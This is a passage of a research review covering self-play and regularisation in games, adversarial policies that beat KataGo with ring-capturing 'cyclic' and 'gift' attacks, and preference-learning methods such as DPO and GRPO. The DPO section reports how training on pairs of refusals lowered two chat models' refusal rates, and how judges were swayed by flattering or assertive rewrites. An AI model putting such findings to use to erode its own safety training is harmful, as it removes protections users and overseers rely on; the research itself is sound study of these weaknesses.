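| 1 | 49 / 32 / 19% | 0.30 | 41 / 33 / 26% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 13 / 61 / 26% | 0.47 | 32 / 34 / 33% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 26 / 5 / 69% | 0.64 | 33 / 33 / 33% | below 0.01 |
| 14 | 87 / 7 / 7% | 0.80 | 33 / 33 / 33% | below 0.01 |

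Without the pull, the policy favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, and after one cycle it is much further from equilibrium than when it started. With the pull, the policy still cycles in the same order, but each update also brings it closer to equilibrium, so it spirals inwards.

Smaller steps alone do not solve the problem. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no pull, a lap near the equilibrium takes about 109 updates and leaves the policy about 20% further from the equilibrium than when it started. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) describes similar behaviour for ordinary gradient descent, which diverges when both players update at once and cycles when they take turns.

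Standard rock-paper-scissors is an easy test of the method because the magnet, equal probabilities, is already the equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a version in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses paper, so the equilibrium is 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. With a pull of strength 1 towards equal probabilities, training would settle at about 31%, 27% and 43%, and an opponent could win an average of 0.23 per game by always playing scissors. Reducing the strength to 0.1 would lower that to about 0.02.

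But a weaker pull requires smaller steps. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence when $\eta \leq \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in a game with one decision per player. In the doubled-stakes game, reducing the pull from 1 to 0.1 reduces the largest step the proof covers from 0.25 to 0.025. One compromise is to start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both during training.

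The proof shows that the latest policy itself approaches the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast, whereas fictitious play needs an average over past policies. The proof does not cover the neural-network version, which applies the update separately at each decision, although that version also converged in the paper's experiments. It also does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because a fixed pull leaves some exploitability. In small games, gradually weakening the pull or letting the magnet follow the policy reduced exploitability about as well as a standard game-solving algorithm. Another method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), resets its reference policy to the current one from time to time, and Holeček and Lisý note that its idealised form provably reaches a Nash equilibrium.

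### Seven thousand training runs

Magnetic mirror descent resembles ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which also limit the size of each update and usually include a bonus for randomness. Rudolph and colleagues therefore asked whether these ordinary methods would work as well if properly tuned. Many researchers had assumed they would not, and had built more elaborate algorithms backed by proofs from game theory.

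The comparison included three ordinary policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) and R-NaD. It also had one method from each of three older families:

- NFSP, based on fictitious play, trains against an average of past policies.
- PSRO, based on a method called double oracle, repeatedly trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far.
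- ESCHER, based on regret minimisation, estimates how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts towards the ones that would have done best over time.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of the seven methods in five games, with three random seeds each. They then ran the five best settings for each method and game with ten new seeds, which brought the total to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The games were Liar's Dice and four games based on tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, in which players cannot see their opponent's moves. The researchers wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in each game.

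None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or regret minimisation outperformed the policy gradient methods, which performed about as well as one another. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of one Hex game but did poorly in most others. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases.

In 2022, Sokota and colleagues found that PPO with default settings did not reliably become less exploitable with training, even in two of the same games. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers used too little regularisation, because settings that suit a single agent include a much smaller bonus for randomness. Their tuning also changed other settings, so the comparison does not show that the bonus alone made the difference.

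The study is much better evidence about small games than about leagues. Its games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, which is a large number for exact calculation but far fewer than StarCraft has. Four of the five games use a board of nine cells. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original NFSP and PSRO, not the dozens of later variants, and none of the methods had AlphaStar's exploiters. The limit of 10 million steps may have hurt PSRO in particular, since each new best response is a full training problem. The researchers say they have not established their hypothesis for hidden-information games in general.

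### Ataraxos

Stratego is a much larger test, with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of the pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned the game with R-NaD, was the strongest earlier program. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the online platform Gravon. Sokota and colleagues add that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced at the 2023 world championship.

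Their own program, Ataraxos, first described in November 2025, learned from scratch by playing against the current version of itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training used strong regularisation and large updates early on, and weak regularisation and small updates later. The magnet for the moves was a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.

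The program remained underdeveloped when the researchers weakened the regularisation too slowly. If they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost most of its randomness, and it stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Tests with three random seeds confirmed that reducing the regularisation and the size of the updates over time both affected playing strength. These tests used a fixed opponent, so they did not directly measure exploitability.

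Before each move, Ataraxos also guesses the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and makes one more regularised update to its policy. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733, below the rating without search. They explain that the search had overfitted to quirks in the network's own play that other opponents did not share.

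Ataraxos played a 20-game series over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else, and beat him with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He received a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The margin was smaller in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side. Without search, the program beat him 26–21 with 3 draws, and with search it beat him 31–14 with 5 draws.

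The program's style fits the account of random play above. Players found its starting positions less predictable than people's and its pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. It also used some bluffs that human experts consider too risky.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, against an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about 160 million games instead of 5.5 billion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of regularisation, since DeepNash was regularised too. Ataraxos had a much faster simulator, different networks and a search procedure, and it skipped training examples it had little to learn from.

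### A real-time game, and noisy estimates

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Players expand over a map, build up armies and try to capture the enemy's general, but they see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against its current copy, with no human games and a reward based only on winning or losing. They regularised the training with a bonus for randomness.

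After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the public two-player ladder. It won 82.5% of its rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers had used human games, extra rewards and a small population of opponents. The new agent beat it 22–1, but also had a different network and a far faster simulator, so the result doesn't show whether the population helped.

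Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds, rather than the latest network. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer faces in training. Fictitious play averages policies rather than parameters, but averaging parameters may serve a similar purpose here with almost no extra computation.

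Self-play in these games also suffers from noisy advantage estimates, a problem easily mistaken for cycling. A policy gradient method reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better it did than a baseline. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual way of estimating advantages stays noisy however good the baseline is. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who chooses at random, heads has an advantage of exactly 0, but each game yields an estimate of 1 or −1. This noise usually fades in a single-agent task as the policy settles on the best actions, but it never fades in a game where good play stays random.

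Fan and Farina address this by estimating the value of every possible action and averaging over the opponent's choices instead of relying on the one that occurred. With accurate estimates, the calculated advantage of heads is 0 every time. In games small enough for an exact calculation, the method lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives, including magnetic mirror descent. Some of the trouble with self-play is therefore statistical noise, which a larger pool of opponents would not remove.

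### Are leagues still necessary?

The success of these programs conflicts less directly with the StarCraft experiments than it may seem to. AlphaStar was already regularised towards its imitation of human players, so DeepMind's tests show that exploiters helped a regularised agent. The tests don't show how well StarCraft self-play would work with a schedule like that of Ataraxos, and none of these later studies tried it.

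Generals.io also differs from StarCraft in that all its units are alike and armies cancel one for one, so no type of unit counters another. StarCraft has many types of unit, and an agent that only varies its actions at random may never find a competent air attack. Specialised opponents and human examples can help it find one, even when regularisation already prevents cycling.

Differences in measurement also make the comparison harder. The evidence for Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent is mainly ratings and win rates, which could miss the kind of forgetting that DeepMind found in AlphaStar's plain self-play agent. Exact exploitability is available only for the small games.

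Holeček and Lisý compared R-NaD with a version that also trained on games simulated by a learned model, and found a difference in robustness. In a 13-card bidding game called Goofspiel, they trained new opponents specifically to beat each finished policy. These opponents won an average of 0.36 against ordinary R-NaD and 0.17 against the new version, summed over both seats, although the results varied widely between training runs. In direct matches, however, they saw no difference in win rate between the new version and the ordinary methods.

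The same experiments don't show a clear best method. R-NaD was much harder to exploit than magnetic mirror descent in Goofspiel, but slightly easier to exploit in a small version of Battleship. Holeček and Lisý also ran magnetic mirror descent with the same generic settings throughout, so better tuning might change the ranking.

Niemeijer's series is stronger evidence than games against unsuspecting opponents, because he had time and a financial reason to look for weaknesses. Still, he had only 20 games to find one. A program trained to beat a frozen copy of Ataraxos could play millions and try strategies that no human expert would consider.

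## Go: superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers have trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of a superhuman Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, normally can't be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

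In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and estimates which moves are most promising and who will win. The program then searches through possible continuations, which makes it stronger than the network alone. The network is trained to predict the results of this search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

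KataGo learned by self-play. Its developer, David Wu, named it after kata, the martial arts exercises people practise without an opponent, as he explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the frozen copy of KataGo, which they called the victim. The adversary started from a random network and used much the same training method as KataGo, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary could query that network but had no access to its weights.

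An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search. The adversary was still rewarded for winning, as in self-play, but its opponents never learned from the games. In effect, the researchers were looking for a best response to KataGo.

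The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. When KataGo played without search, the adversary got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

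A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the adversary's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

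This is known as the cyclic attack. The name refers to the ring of stones and has nothing to do with strategic cycles.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points because they come from only 50 games each, but search clearly helped, though it did not solve the problem. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

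### A strong record and a weak worst case

The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, and even novices could beat it. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, which is a strategic cycle. An Elo rating based only on the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human player.

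If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averaged about 0.95 per game against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is therefore close to the maximum of 1, although hardly any ordinary opponent could beat it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top account of games by Czarnecki and colleagues, in which very strong players reliably beat very weak ones. Either the account does not hold for Go, or KataGo is much further from perfect play than its results against people and other programs suggest.

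People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, when a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. 권 (2026) describes the series as a comeback in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin apparently won by playing well, without the cyclic attack.

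Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, and a player that loses to novices should win almost no games against such programs. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

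### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the program is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. They wanted a program that avoided losing blunders a human would not make, and that an adversary would need a lot of compute to learn to beat. They also wanted extra search to correct any remaining weaknesses efficiently.

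Wu had already begun to defend KataGo by training it on attack positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a KataGo network using just 32 visits won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

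KataGo's later networks had more than twice as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues got a similar result. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but further training raised its win rate to 92%. That training used 8% as much compute as the defence and changed the adversary's strategy only slightly.

More search reduced KataGo's losses. One cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits by making KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring.

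They also found an attack that does not involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. But the adversary arranges the stones so that the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. It became less effective than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

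The second defence trained KataGo against the adversaries themselves. In each of nine rounds, the defender first learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, when playing with 256 visits. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The adversary's training used 26% as much computing power as the defender's.

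The researchers also tested the final defender against an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found another form of the attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high levels of search, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

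KataGo and the other vulnerable programs are all known or thought to use convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, in which each layer can directly combine information from points anywhere on the board, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

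An adversary trained further against this program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

### Is self-play the cause?

Convolutional networks are apparently not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely one. If a program wrongly judges its rings to be safe, its opponent in training is a copy that makes the same mistake. The copy is therefore unlikely to attack a ring, and the program rarely loses a game because of one. The reward then contains almost no information about the error, so nothing would push the program to correct it. This differs from rock-paper-scissors, where self-play keeps the learner cycling through strategies.

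This is a hypothesis, and the same results have other possible explanations. They overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A self-play opponent shares the program's blind spots | Programs trained on other players' games should be much less vulnerable |
| Convolutional networks handle large shapes badly | Networks that can relate distant points directly should be safe |
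| Large rings are rare in ordinary games | Programs trained on ordinary games should be vulnerable, whoever played them |
| Networks learn particular cases without the general rule | Training on known attacks should stop those attacks but not new variants |

Wu had proposed the convolutional explanation. A network that passes information from point to point might count the empty points beside a group by adding them up along its stones. If the stones form a ring, the count could continue around it and include the same points twice. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself matters. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and the network's internal activity diverged sharply at one of its later layers.

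The transformer's losses show that avoiding convolutions does not remove the weakness, but the type of network may still affect how serious it is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that also had transformer layers. Using 24 games from the cyclic adversary, they estimated that the attack had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against the hybrid.

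Their experiment also bears on self-play, although they did not design it to test that. Both networks learned from one million games between strong human players, without self-play. If self-play were necessary for the weakness, the convolutional network should have been mostly safe. Its 70% figure fits better with large rings being too rare in ordinary games, human or computer, for a network to learn how they work. This evidence is limited because 24 games is a small sample and the networks were much weaker than KataGo.

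In his interview, Wu describes how a network could go wrong when examples are rare. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is usually false and will not protect the group. This rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because two eyes that look false may keep the whole group alive. A network trained on few such groups could apply the rule to them anyway, because it works elsewhere. People also find this exception confusing at first, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

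Self-play could still contribute by keeping these positions rare. A program that has not learned to capture a ring will not steer its opponent into building one, so its training games contain few examples to learn from. On this view, the main problem is that too few rings appear in training, and self-play is one of several possible causes.

Rarity alone does not explain why the defences failed, since the nine rounds supplied many games with rings. Forgetting old attacks does not seem to explain it either. Tseng and colleagues played every defender against every adversary, and the later defenders could typically still beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least 16 visits, unlike the self-play agents that lost to their own ancestors in StarCraft II. The defenders' training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped.

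The evidence therefore suggests that the networks generalised poorly. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained against, but the next adversary could find a variation that they misjudged. Having the defender regularly play one opponent unlike itself, in addition to self-play, did not prevent this.

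A more varied pool of adversaries might work better. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, which limited the number of attacks the defender could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate many different adversaries with less computing power, and using training methods that either maintain a population of policies, as AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters, or aim directly at equilibrium, as DeepNash's does. They did not test these methods. To test the self-play hypothesis directly, researchers could train equally strong Go programs with and without varied opponents, then attack each with equal effort.

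### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in the interview that making networks reliable in these positions is still an open research problem. With examples added by hand, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But the outcome of a fight around a ring depends on many details, such as the number of empty points beside each group, the size of the eyes and whether three or four groups are involved. Wu expects the network to keep misjudging some combinations of these details, because there are too many to cover with examples.

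The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current versions. KataGo released transformer-based networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted them, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but its announcement includes no results against cyclic attacks.

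## Preference pairs and group scores: learning from differences alone

Developers often train language models on comparisons, even though a model has no opponent when it answers a question. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is usually easier than scoring each answer consistently. The rejected answer then serves as a kind of opponent, because the chosen answer's reward depends on how the two differ.

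### From pairs to a reward

In the older method, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers from these choices. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score of an answer $y$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage.

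Like Elo ratings, these scores are determined by the data only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. The constant can differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant doesn't change which policy is best under the penalty; it matters only if someone reads the score as an absolute grade.

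Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, needs no separate reward model. They start from the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference, and the loss contains only the language model $\pi_\theta$ and its reference:

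$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss falls as the gap between the two logarithms grows, no matter what causes it to grow. Suppose the reference model gives both answers a probability of 10%, and $\beta = 1$.

| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
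|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| After training, outcome A | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.22 |
| After training, outcome B | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.22 |

In both outcomes the chosen answer is four times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in outcome B the model has become less likely to give the answer people preferred, and the loss does not depend on what it writes instead.

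Whether training favours an answer also depends on the answers it is paired with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses an idealised training step and finds that DPO makes an answer more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts. At the start, the model predicts 50% for every pair, so a mediocre answer becomes more likely if it is paired with bad answers and less likely if it is paired with good ones.

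### When both answers become less likely

Outcome B is common in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, where the probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss goes down. They reproduced it in a very small setting, training each model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each answer was a single token (a word or part of a word). The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

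| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | yes |

The drop in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the lost probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

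A small DPO step would always make the chosen answer more likely if the model could adjust each answer separately, but answers in a neural network share parameters. A simplified example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the network represents each word by two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness: Yes is (2, 0), No is (−2, 1) and Never is (−3, 0). Training shifts the network's internal state along the difference between No and Never, (1, 1). Multiplying that shift by each word's numbers and adding the results gives the change in the word's score: +2 for Yes, −1 for No and −3 for Never. No has gained on Never, as intended, but Yes has gained on both because the negative meaning that No and Never share cancels out of the difference. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which displacement gets worse as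 the network's representations of the two answers become more alike.

This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each write two answers per request, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Using only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations raised refusals instead. Adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

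Displacement thus requires both the relative loss, which permits it, and the shared representations, which cause it. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

Later work confirms that chosen answers often become less likely during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers also fall on test data, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) finds severe drops for many chosen summaries after a single pass through the data. In an experiment with a small model, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured an average fall in the natural logarithm of the answer's probability of 11.90 for chosen answers and 26.35 for rejected ones. A fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, but in a 100-token answer,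 an 11% drop in each token's probability is enough to produce it.

Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* emphasises the effect of continuing to suppress a rejected answer that is already very unlikely. This does little more to teach the preference, but it can move probability to whatever the model already favoured, so the proposed remedy is to suppress such answers less strongly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a large part of the drop to a few outlying tokens. The harm is easier to see in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at it.

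### Improving a model with answers weaker than its own

Because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, the chosen answer doesn't have to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, collected pairs in which both answers came from models weaker than the one they were training. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

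They then repeated the comparison with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

After training on pairs that ranked answers with three headings above answers with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in the data had more than three. The pairs favored more headings but set no upper limit. This is useful when the pairs favor correct arithmetic, since an answer can't be too correct, but not when they favor longer or more flattering answers.

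At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an open chat model. The original recipe used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o. They instead paired answers from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. DPO on these cheaper pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

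A proof for a much simpler kind of model suggests why this works. In the proof, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it is more accurate the closer it is to the correct direction. Training moves the student along the difference between the stronger teacher and the weaker one, which points partly in the correct direction however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference is error, but in so many dimensions it is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so it seldom makes them worse unless training goes on too long.

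Absolute quality still matters somewhat. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger gap in quality gave better results, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than the gap would predict. Two pairings made the student worse. Both used chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a model nearly as good, and the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

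### Judging two answers together or one at a time

When two answers are about equally good, a judge that has to pick one may base the choice on something irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judges saw both answers together, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

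An unresponsive judge would also have few reversals, so this result alone doesn't show that separate scores are better. In a second experiment, the prompts gave explicit formatting instructions, so a program could check the quality of the answers. For pairs that followed every instruction equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. The same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, though ties were allowed. Tripathi and colleagues also made answers that broke an instruction sound more assertive. Judges comparing the two answers directly then picked the one that followed the instructions much less often, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

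These experiments tested judges but did not train a model on their verdicts. They covered three kinds of distraction and left out OpenAI's GPT models. They also did not ask the judges to reason before answering, though doing so might have helped. Separate scores can also miss subtle differences and vary from one judge to another.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found a similar pattern in reward models trained on human choices. The models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, closely matched a rule of always picking the longer answer.

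### Scoring answers against others by the same model

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so no judge has to compare anything. The most common training method in this area nevertheless makes the reward relative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write several answers to the same question and rates each against the others. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ as

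$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}.$$

Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model would do on each question. GRPO uses the group's mean score $\bar{r}$ instead, which saves much of the computation. Dividing by the spread $s$ puts all groups on the same scale.

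Suppose a model writes four bad answers to one question and four good answers to another.

| Scores | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

Training reinforces the best of the four bad answers exactly as strongly as the perfect one, and it suppresses an answer that scores 0.8 as strongly as one that scores 0. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how the spread is computed. Dividing by $G-1$ inside the square root would give 1.22 instead of 1.41, but the two groups would still match.

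### What cancels and what does not

Subtracting the group mean is less of a problem than the table suggests. Because an answer's own score is part of the mean,

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\left(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}\right),$$

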